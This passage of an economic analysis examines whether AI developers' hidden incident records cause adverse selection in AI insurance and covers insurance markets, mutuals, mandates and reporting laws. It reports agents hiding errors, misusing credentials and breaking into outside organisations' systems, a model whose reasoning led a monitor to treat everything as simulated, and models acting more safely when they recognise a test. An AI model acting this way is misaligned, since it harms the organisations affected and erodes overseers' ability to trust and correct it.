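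OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four are not comparable. In September, OpenAI published six cases as the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They included models hiding errors and misusing credentials during training and testing (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Anthropic's four all involve unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. An insurer that concluded from the totals that OpenAI was nearly five times as risky would partly be penalising it for reporting more kinds of misbehaviour.

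If a developer delays publishing its cases, it can always have some that are unpublished. Suppose it notices 19 cases a year as they happen and publishes each one after 98 days, the time between the Medicare breach and its publication. On an average day it will have 19 × 98 / 365, or about five, unpublished cases. If it published each case after six days, as Anthropic did with its first three, it would usually have none.

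Five hidden cases wouldn't necessarily cause adverse selection. If every developer published the same share of its cases, such as 14 of every 19, insurers could allow for the missing ones, and the published counts would still rank developers correctly. Adverse selection can arise when developers hide different shares. If two developers each publish 14 cases, but one has a single unpublished case and the other has 15, an insurer will think they have equal totals when the second has about twice as many (29 versus 15).

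### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Public records could replace private ones if they covered the same kinds of losses. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND, examines insurers' regulatory filings, incident databases, state laws and records of federal lawsuits (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

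In the public AI Incident Database, 599 of 713 incidents involving generative AI (84%) were about misinformation and deepfakes. A separate database contained 249 lawsuits over generative AI, of which 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or improper model training.

Neither collection would help much in pricing the 2026 agent incidents. Only 114 of the 713 incidents concern anything other than misinformation and deepfakes, and those 114 have to cover every other way generative AI can go wrong. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that use AI barely appear in the data. An insurer also can't estimate how often an incident leads to a lawsuit by dividing lawsuits by incidents, because most of the lawsuits are about how developers trained their models, not what the models did.

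The copyright suits bear directly on developers. A developer knows how it obtained its training data and its insurer may not, so this could be the kind of private knowledge that adverse selection requires. But it wouldn't appear in a log of agents' misbehaviour, so an insurer worried about another settlement like the one Anthropic reached over pirated books should ask where the data came from.

Incident databases are a skewed sample because they can only include incidents that become public. A deepfake of a politician usually becomes public the day someone posts it, but Anthropic's incidents from April couldn't have entered any public database until the end of July. According to Hinton, RAND itself cautions that the confirmation of incidents is incomplete.

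*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a separate analysis of public incidents, warns that reporting bias may hide how common different harms are. It also found that most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI system. Some of them may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was, so they are unlikely to report the harm or sue.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Because the database's editors add entries after the incidents occur, a rise in entries may reflect more reporting or faster editing as well as more incidents.

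METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection but closer to what an insurer of developers would want. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention and scores each for overreach and deception. Of these, 25 involved both. The scores are useful for studying how agents misbehave, but an insurer also needs to know what each case cost.

### Do near misses predict losses?

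Near misses are worth collecting for pricing only if they help predict claims. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, milder misbehaviour came before the serious incidents. OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face attack it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. In both cases at least some of the signs were public, so an attentive insurer could have read them.

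But it is easy to find warning signs after an accident. Suppose developers record 1,000 minor cases of recklessness in a year, and two of them lead to serious incidents. Both incidents may have had clear warning signs, yet each minor case had only a 1-in-500 chance of leading to a serious incident. To judge whether the signs were useful, an insurer would also have to know about the 998 cases that did not lead to one.

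The near-miss log may also leave out the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its three July incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, but a developer that built its log only from the monitors that missed it would give its insurer a list that understated the risk.

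Developers can rerun AI near misses, which is an advantage over near misses in most industries. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript, and it continued the attack in most of these reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. An insurer that saw only the original incident could easily have concluded that the model would reliably stop itself.

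Anthropic also built a simulation of the kind of faulty test that led to the incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a developer accidentally ran five such tests a year, it could expect about four harmful actions with Mythos 5 and about 1.5 with a newer model. An insurer can't use reruns to predict how many faulty tests there will be or to estimate what the harm would cost.

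The 30% figure is also somewhat doubtful. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. The models might be more careful if they thought the harm was real. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is.

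The relevance of Anthropic's four incidents also depends on which policy the insurer is selling. All four happened in tests without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic's released products have. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of those products, would have blocked the three July incidents. The incidents are therefore fairly weak evidence about claims from customers who use Claude at work, but much better evidence about accidents in Anthropic's own testing.

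Car insurers have enough customers to test whether near misses predict claims. Many now track how often a driver brakes hard and use it to set the premium. If 5% of gentle drivers and 6% of hard-braking drivers make a claim each year, an insurer needs about 8,000 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

Serious accidents at frontier developers are too rare for the same test to work. Suppose that developers with many near misses average 0.3 serious accidents a year, and those with few average 0.1. A researcher would need roughly 75 developer-years of records from each group to detect the difference. With three developers in each group, that would take 25 years, and the early records would describe models long out of use. Near-miss counts might still predict accidents very well, but insurers would have to accept them based on an argument about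 causes.

Insurers could run the test on deployers much sooner. If 2% of businesses whose agents rarely attempt a forbidden action make a claim each year, compared with 4% of those whose agents often do, about 1,100 businesses in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would be much more informative than a guess, though it wouldn't prove that near misses predict a frontier developer's losses.

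Insurers would first need to know which claims involved AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses put AI second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of their biggest risks, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Allianz says that many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz has a reason to think so because it sells insurance, but the labelling problem is real. If an insurer records an AI agent's costly mistake as an ordinary cyber claim, it can't check whether that customer's near misses gave any warning.

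## Does the insurance market for AI developers show adverse selection?

AI insurance consists of two markets. A handful of frontier developers buy cover for themselves, and each holds the records of its own failures. Deployers buy cover for their use of models that others developed. Insurers are cautious in both markets, but a deployer usually has no private record of how the model has failed, because the developer holds that record. Scarce cover for deployers is therefore weak evidence that developers' secrecy has caused adverse selection.

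### What developers have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal, one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in court. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor, so the cover equalled at most 0.5% of that amount.

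A month earlier, a federal judge had given preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a group of authors, five times OpenAI's reported limit. Accounts differ on who paid. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds, and EconoFact considers the split unclear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid some of it.

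Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on October 26, 2026. In it, the company told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

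Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The warning is therefore poor evidence of what insurers have offered Anthropic. The settlement is better evidence, because it was an actual cost that exceeded the company's cover.

Trout describes three ordinary kinds of policy that developers may already hold. Technology errors-and-omissions cover can pay when a customer sues over bad code or wrong information. General liability cover pays for injuries and damaged property, and cyber cover occasionally applies when an AI agent makes a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers expect them to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

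Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude some catastrophic risks: war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Per-claim limits can reduce coverage further. In his example, a company with a $5 million limit per claim has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and its insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

Business customers practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance, so a developer's private knowledge has little effect on whether it buys those policies. Adverse selection is more plausible in coverage that a developer chooses to buy, such as OpenAI's policy for emerging AI risks.

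### Hidden records or liabilities too large to insure?

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked enough capacity for model providers and couldn't afford a mistake that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", as quoted by Asianet Newsable. His explanation doesn't involve secrecy, but Aon works for OpenAI, so he had little reason to blame developers' records.

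Other explanations are more ambiguous. EconoFact says that insurers lack reliable incident data for predicting large AI losses. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of losses beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Insurers might lack data and expertise because developers withhold information, or because the technology is too new for anyone to have either.

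Cover in other industries gives a rough idea of how much capital is available. Trout finds that the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are worth low billions of dollars, and that no company's policies add up to more than about $20 billion. A disaster that cost $100 billion would exceed that even if Anthropic gave every insurer its complete logs. But a shortage of capital can't by itself explain why OpenAI's cover was limited to $300 million or less when an airline can buy several times as much.

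Correlated losses could explain some of the gap. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $200 million to any one cause. It already covers 2,000 businesses that use OpenAI's models, each for up to $1 million, and it estimates that a serious fault in the models would cost it the full limit on 5% of them, or $100 million. That leaves $100 million of cover it can offer OpenAI. Airlines don't have this problem, because a crash doesn't produce claims from thousands of the insurer's other customers.

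Hidden information could also explain some of the gap, but the reported prices don't match the best-known model of it. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, insurers sell low-risk customers a small amount of cover at a low rate per dollar. Trout's contacts suggested that developers could get a small amount at a high rate, 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.3–3% for typical errors-and-omissions policies. The comparison isn't decisive, because developers may be riskier than other technology companies, and insurers that can't tell safer developers from riskier ones may assume that all of them are high-risk.

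Copyright is the best candidate for a case where a developer's private knowledge mattered to insurers. S&P Global describes the authors' claims against Anthropic as covering about half a million pirated books, so the settlement works out at roughly $3,000 a book. If Anthropic had bought extra cover because it knew how it had obtained its books, this would have been a clear case of adverse selection. There is no public evidence that it did, and a company exploiting such a secret would have tried to buy enough cover to pay the settlement. Every insurer has known about the risk since the settlement, so reluctance to cover copyright claims no longer depends on what developers are hiding.

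OpenAI's cover is also limited evidence because of its timing. The Financial Times reported the $300 million figure nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Insurers may have suspected that there were incidents they hadn't heard about, but they can't have been reacting to the ones that became public in 2026.

### When the buyer has $131 billion

In the standard models, buyers dislike risk enough to pay more than their expected loss. That is doubtful for the richest developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand.

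A firm worth $1 billion with a 5% chance of losing $300 million has an expected loss of $15 million. Under the standard assumption of logarithmic utility, it would pay up to $17.7 million for full cover, or 18% more than its expected loss. A firm worth $131 billion facing the same risk would pay only about $16,000 above its expected loss. If an insurer added even 1% ($150,000) for expenses, the richer firm would do better to carry the risk itself.

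This overstates Anthropic's ability to absorb losses, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But it suggests that when a rich developer buys cover, it often does so for another reason, such as to meet the terms of a customer's contract or to get an insurer's help with claims.

Adverse selection can occur even with a single buyer, when there is no pool for anyone to leave. Suppose a developer knows whether its expected loss under a $300 million policy is $10 million or $30 million a year, but the insurer considers the two equally likely. At a premium of $20 million, a developer that is nearly indifferent to risk buys only if its expected loss is $30 million, and the insurer then expects to lose $10 million. So the insurer has to charge $30 million, and a developer with an expected loss of $10 million doesn't buy.

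With so few customers, however, the insurer can afford to investigate each one. A $300 million policy priced at 8% of its limit brings in a $24 million premium, and a $1 million inspection would use about 4% of that. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers. An insurer can refuse to quote a price until it has seen the developer's logs, which a seller of thousands of small policies can't do for each customer. The price then depends much more on what the developer showed the insurer than on the average risk of all developers.

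Captives make it even harder to interpret which developers buy insurance and which don't. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI discussed setting one up, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that it considered using some of its investors' money to insure itself. In Akerlof's model, a buyer that leaves is safer than average, but a developer that sets up a captive may be safe and unwilling to keep overpaying, or it may have liabilities so large that no insurer will cover them. It may also just want privacy, since Trout lists weaker information-sharing requirements among the advantages of captives. If the captive then buys reinsurance, the problem of hidden information remains, because the reinsurer has to decide how far to trust the developer's account of its own risk.

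Some reckless developers might even buy less cover than careful ones. Trout notes that overconfident buyers tend to go without insurance while anxious ones buy it, a pattern economists call advantageous selection. It isn't clear whether this applies to firms, but he considers overconfidence common in young companies that depend on venture capital. A developer with little money has another reason to go without insurance, because if an accident would bankrupt it, much of the payout would go to victims it couldn't have paid itself.

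A researcher could rank five developers by their insurance cover and by their later losses. The two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times, but they could also match because large developers have more of both. OpenAI's coverage limit, the best-known figure, is also in dispute.

### Insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies

Most deployers have had AI cover by default, because their liability and cyber policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI". S&P Global quotes Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, as saying that many insurers don't know they could face claims from people injured through the use of AI. Testudo sells AI cover, so it gains if insurers worry about this.

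CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. It also reports, citing an April article in The Information, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests to exclude AI damage from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so these figures don't show how many deployers have lost cover.

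Many insurers are using wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most general liability policies build on. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to a company's products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), has seen insurers file more often to use the forms and expects them to adopt the exclusions soon, but how widely they do so may not be clear until policies come up for renewal.

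By December, it was clearer which way the market was moving than how far it had moved. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes the end of silent AI as a faster repeat of what happened in cyber insurance. His example is a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. An insurer could fear that outcome even if the manufacturer had told it everything. Lyons also expects disputes over what the exclusions cover, because ISO's definition of generative AI is broad.

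A few insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley asks customers about their AI governance before covering them. CSIS puts the highest limits for such products at $25–50 million per customer. That may be enough for a shop with a faulty chatbot, but it would have covered at most 3% of Anthropic's settlement.

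CSIS argues that insurers are withdrawing because they can't see how customers use AI. That probably contributes, but known claims are also rising quickly. CSIS cites Testudo's figures, which show that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. If an insurer excludes AI from every customer's policy, that alone doesn't show whether it is reacting to those lawsuits, to correlated losses or to hidden risks.

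### What a deployer can and can't know

A deployer knows how carefully its staff check a model's work, and its insurer may not. But the deployer usually doesn't know how often the developer's engineers have seen the model fail. The insurer may be equally ignorant of this, in which case the deployer has no information advantage to exploit.

For example, half of an insurer's customers might be careful and half careless, with each customer knowing its own type but the insurer unable to tell them apart. They all use the same model, and only its developer knows whether the model's failure rate is low or high. Everyone else considers the two equally likely. The customers' expected yearly losses are:

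| Customer | Low failure rate | High failure rate | Rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $5,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Careless | $15,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |

Each customer will pay up to 1.2 times its expected loss. When the failure rate is unknown, the average expected loss is $20,000, but careful customers will pay only $12,000. They leave, and the premium rises to $30,000. If the developer then opens its records and the failure rate is low, the average across all customers falls to $10,000, but careful customers will now pay only $6,000, so they stay out and the premium settles at $15,000. If the rate is high, careful customers also stay out and the premium settles at $45,000.

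In this example, the developer's records change the price of insurance, but the insurer can't tell from them which customers are careful. To bring careful customers back, the insurer has to learn about customers' own controls. The records would still be useful in practice, because uncertainty about a shared model affects every policy at once and insurers charge for that uncertainty.

Some deployers know more about a model than their insurers do. A developer might privately warn a large customer about a fault, or a bank might test several models and keep the results to itself. If the bank then bought more cover because its preferred model did badly, that would be adverse selection based on the developer's product. Switching to a cheaper, riskier model after buying cover would be moral hazard instead.

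Contracts also affect which company's insurer needs the developer's records. Jia and colleagues say that model providers usually add liability waivers, and CSIS says that caps on a vendor's liability leave deployers with the remaining risk. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit. When such a promise covers a deployer's loss, Anthropic has to pay for it, so Anthropic's insurer has more reason to care about the company's records.

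The new exclusions might create adverse selection where there was little before. Suppose 1,000 businesses have policies that silently cover AI. Of these, 100 use AI heavily and have expected AI losses of $50,000 a year each, while the other 900 have expected AI losses of $1,000 a year each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge every business $5,900 a year to cover AI losses. Light users overpay, but they may stay because they need the policy for other risks.

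If the insurer excludes AI and sells AI cover as a $5,900 add-on, light users don't buy it, and the price rises towards $50,000. Insurers can avoid this by asking how much each customer uses AI, as long as they can check the answers. If an insurer introduces exclusions now and reports in 2028 that only heavy users buy AI cover, its own exclusions may be the cause.

### What 600 insurance buyers said they wanted

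Jia and colleagues' survey found more demand for AI insurance among firms that had suffered severe AI failures. This finding is often the closest thing to evidence of adverse selection in this market. In February 2025, they surveyed 100 people in each of the six largest insurance markets: China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Respondents had to understand roughly what generative AI is, use it at work, and make or influence insurance decisions. Their organisations had to have bought or renewed insurance within the past three years.

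These rules make sense for a study of potential customers, but they exclude some of the firms that matter most for testing adverse selection. A business that has dropped its insurance because it considers itself safe wouldn't qualify, nor would one that avoids AI.

To measure demand, the survey asked whether respondents thought their current insurance covered AI risks and how much extra they would pay for such cover. More than 60% of medium and large firms thought they already had it. That doesn't show they chose to buy it, since many may have been covered by policies that didn't mention AI ("silent AI").

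More than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, but they didn't have to commit to buying it. Even purchases wouldn't be enough to show adverse selection without data on later claims, since a firm that had a severe failure in 2024 may have fixed the cause by 2025.

Frequent users of AI also wanted more cover. That could be ordinary demand, just as owners of large houses want more fire insurance than owners of small ones. An insurer can ask how often a firm uses AI and charge accordingly. Jia and colleagues checked that their results held after accounting for firm size, country, industry, risk exposure and earlier failures, but an insurer could ask about most of those too. Adverse selection would require the firms to know something about their risk that insurers couldn't learn or price.

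Firms that don't want cover aren't necessarily safer. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay at least 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium and large ones. Jia and colleagues attribute this both to small firms' sensitivity to cost and to their belief that they face less risk. A small firm might therefore go without cover because it can't afford even a fair premium.

The survey supports the claim that many businesses want AI insurance, but it doesn't show that riskier businesses would buy more at the same price. It also provides almost no information about frontier developers, whose purchases are much larger and individually negotiated.

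### A mutual or a mandate

If developers can hide their records and leave for a captive when a premium looks too high, one remedy is to restrict both choices. Trout proposes a law requiring the few developers at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude threats such as a critical infrastructure failure or a biological attack. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a pure captive, which insures only its parent company, wouldn't count.

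Trout expects that insurers wouldn't offer enough cover by themselves once the requirement went much past $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual. If they didn't, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, in which it makes insurers share the risk. The two would differ from today's market in who sees a developer's records and who can leave:

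| Arrangement | Who sees a developer's incident records | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Individually negotiated policy | The insurer, as far as the developer agrees | The developer or the insurer |
| Captive | The developer, and any reinsurer that insists | The developer has already left the ordinary market |
| Voluntary mutual | The mutual's staff, who work for rival developers | Any member |
| Mutual under a mandate | The mutual's staff | No frontier developer, unless another insurer qualifies |
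| Joint underwriting association under a mandate | The association's engineers | Neither developers nor the insurers the law compels to take part |

The right to leave matters most when the insurer can't see the developers' records. Suppose a mutual has five members. One is careful and has an expected loss of $10 million a year, while the other four have expected losses of $40 million each. The mutual can't tell them apart, so it charges all five the average, $34 million. In a voluntary mutual, the careful developer would probably leave because it overpays by $24 million, and the others' contributions would then rise to $40 million each. Under a mandate, it would have to stay and subsidise its rivals.

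A mandate therefore stops developers from leaving but does not make the price any fairer. To set a fairer price, the mutual has to read the records. Trout argues that a mutual would be good at this because members monitor one another and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. The mutual would also have unusual leverage under a mandate, since a developer that refused to open its logs might have nowhere else to buy the cover it needs.

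American nuclear insurers are Trout's main precedent. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool whose engineers inspect reactors and adjust premiums, is the only seller of certain cover that the law requires reactor operators to buy. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. So a small, specialised insurer can get detailed records from companies that can't easily switch to another insurer.

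But the history of nuclear insurance is also evidence that hidden records are not the only obstacle to coverage. Trout says that nuclear plants had no insurance in the industry's early days, when commercial operators had hardly any incidents to hide. The government intervened to get insurers to take part, and both insurers and operators made clear that it would have to provide a backstop. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses.

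Nuclear operators also had less reason than AI developers to hide incidents from one another. Many were utilities with their own service areas, so a rival couldn't easily win their customers by learning about a faulty valve. An AI developer's incident file might show competitors how its next model works or which safeguards its products lack. Members of an AI mutual might therefore want its staff to see as little as possible of their own logs, even if they wanted thorough inspections of everyone else's.

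Five members are also too few to spread a $2 billion loss well. If they shared it equally, each would pay $400 million, including the developer that caused the accident. That gives every member some reason to be careful and to monitor the others. But if one flaw affected three developers' models and each had a $2 billion claim, the mutual would owe $6 billion. It would probably need reinsurance, and reinsurers would have to trust its account of records they couldn't read.

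Cost is another obstacle. Trout's contacts quoted premiums of 6–10% of the limit for smaller policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller frontier developer might not be able to. However, Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a company's activity. He also accepts that a mandate would halt AI development if nobody offered the cover, so the law would have to secure a supply of insurance first.

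Barring captives is the most contentious part of the proposal. Trout contrasts the proposal with a broader mandate that would require many developers and deployers to hold about $100 million of cover and would allow both captives and exclusions. He expects the largest AI companies to insure themselves under that mandate, which would leave outside insurers without their records. Yet a company with enough money to pay victims could reasonably object to paying an insurer as well. Trout answers that a captive would do little to correct overconfidence or the pressure to race ahead of rivals. This argument concerns safety more than compensation, and it depends on the outside insurer judging the risk better than the developer does.

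Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do that, and Trout agrees that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. Another objection, based on his work, is that if cautious developers are the ones who buy insurance voluntarily, forcing everyone into the same pool could transfer money from them to overconfident developers.

A monopoly insurer might also use what it learns to hold back safety standards. In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether a company met the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping those standards from rising. If one member's records revealed a much safer way to contain agents, the insurer might prefer that it not become standard practice. Trout would address this by making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that the insurer could save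 money only by preventing accidents.

A mandated insurer could also lobby to weaken liability law. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people would push back, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. The study is the most useful of these points, but a single insurer for the whole AI industry might be better organised than insurers were then.

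Trout also takes seriously the risk that private oversight would crowd out public oversight. If the mutual had the best engineers and the only complete set of incident records, a government might never learn to judge those records itself. He notes that the two can work together, since insurers can develop a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags. But this works only if someone in government can tell whether the insurers are right.

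## Does the model apply to reporting to regulators?

Adverse selection is the wrong model for reporting to regulators. A government that orders AI developers to report incidents charges no premium, so safer developers have no insurance pool to leave, and it can fine a developer that refuses to answer. A developer deciding whether to report is more like a driver deciding whether to leave a note after scraping a parked car. A driver who leaves a note is fairly certain to have to pay for the damage, which they could avoid by driving off if nobody saw.

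### When it pays to own up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people will come forward. Someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a fine of *r*. If that person stays silent, the authorities investigate with probability *p* and impose a fine of *s*. A person who is indifferent to risk reports if:

r ≤ p × s

Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden breach and fines the firm 100 when it does. Hiding the breach costs the firm 20 on average, so the firm reports if the fine for a reported breach is below 20. A firm that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat higher fine in exchange for certainty.

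If the regulator sets the lower fine at 20 or just under, firms have about as much reason to prevent breaches as before, and the regulator has fewer firms to inspect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have had a breach. Without self-reporting, the regulator inspects 200 firms, catches 20 of the 100 and collects 2,000 in fines. With self-reporting, the 100 firms pay 20 each, which also comes to 2,000, and the regulator inspects only 180 of the other 900.

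Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people still fail to report. The reduction in the penalty for reporting may be too small. Some people underestimate the penalty, or don't realise they have done anything reportable. Others know that the authorities are unlikely to catch them. The last explanation is especially relevant to AI developers because most of the evidence is in their own logs. When Anthropic told two organisations that its models had broken into their systems, neither had noticed. If a firm faces a fine of 100 and the chance of discovery is 20%, it will report only if reporting costs it no more than 20. If the chance is 2%, that limit falls to 2.

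Fines are the only cost of reporting in this model, but a report can also bring bad publicity, paperwork and lawsuits. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, add that cost. In their model, firms report breaches to an authority, which uses the reports to help other firms protect themselves. A reported breach carries no fine, but reporting it costs the firm *d*. If an audit uncovers a breach the firm didn't report, the firm pays *d* anyway, plus a fine of *S*. It reports only if the chance of an audit is at least:

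a = d / (d + S)

In one illustration, the fine equals the direct damage from a breach and reporting the breach costs a fifth as much, so the authority has to audit about 17% of firms.

In Laube and Böhme's model, an audit always finds a breach but can't show whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. The firms in the illustration miss 20% of their own breaches, so out of 100 they would report the 80 they noticed, and audits would catch about three of the other 20. The only firms fined would be ones that failed to notice a breach. Fining them seems harsh, but it gives firms a reason to look for breaches.

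The model has only two identical firms, so its general conclusions are more useful than its numbers. Mandatory reporting works best when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, the authority gives useful advice, and firms detect most of their own breaches. Otherwise the audits and fines can cost more than they save.

### What breach laws achieved

California's 2002 law made firms notify people whose unencrypted personal data they had lost, and other states copied it. Laube and Böhme say that the law produced a lot of reports, partly because firms had little to fear from compensation claims. This fits their model, since reporting cost firms little at first, though the cost rose as more victims sued.

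Publicity can cost a company more than lawsuits. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that companies lose an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $210 million. By their formula, a $1 million fine for not reporting would give that company a financial reason to report only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. Many companies report anyway, which suggests that they expect breaches of personal data to be discovered, for instance when banks trace stolen card numbers to one shop, or that they simply obey the law.

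The best-known study of whether these laws reduced harm is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. This benefit is modest, but complaints may understate it, because a letter about a breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

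The laws may have done more for insurers. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most early cyber policies covered little except data breaches, because firms had to report those, which gave insurers some figures. Ransomware, espionage and attacks that knocked websites offline mostly stayed hidden. This is probably the best example of a reporting law helping an insurance market to form. But the laws also created new costs that firms wanted to insure, such as notifying customers and defending lawsuits. Insurers might have started with data breaches for that reason alone.

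Congress passed a broader law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It followed major attacks such as the one on the Colonial fuel pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It would give critical infrastructure organisations 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But the duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline.

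The rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many comments on the proposal had asked CISA to narrow it and reduce the paperwork. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, so more than four years after Congress acted, the law provides no evidence on whether mandatory reporting helps insurers. It shows how long a government can take to start collecting data. Such a delay matters for AI because a record may lose most of its value within a year.

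### What AI developers have to report

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details.

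| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | A critical safety incident | A serious incident, such as a death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days |
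| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

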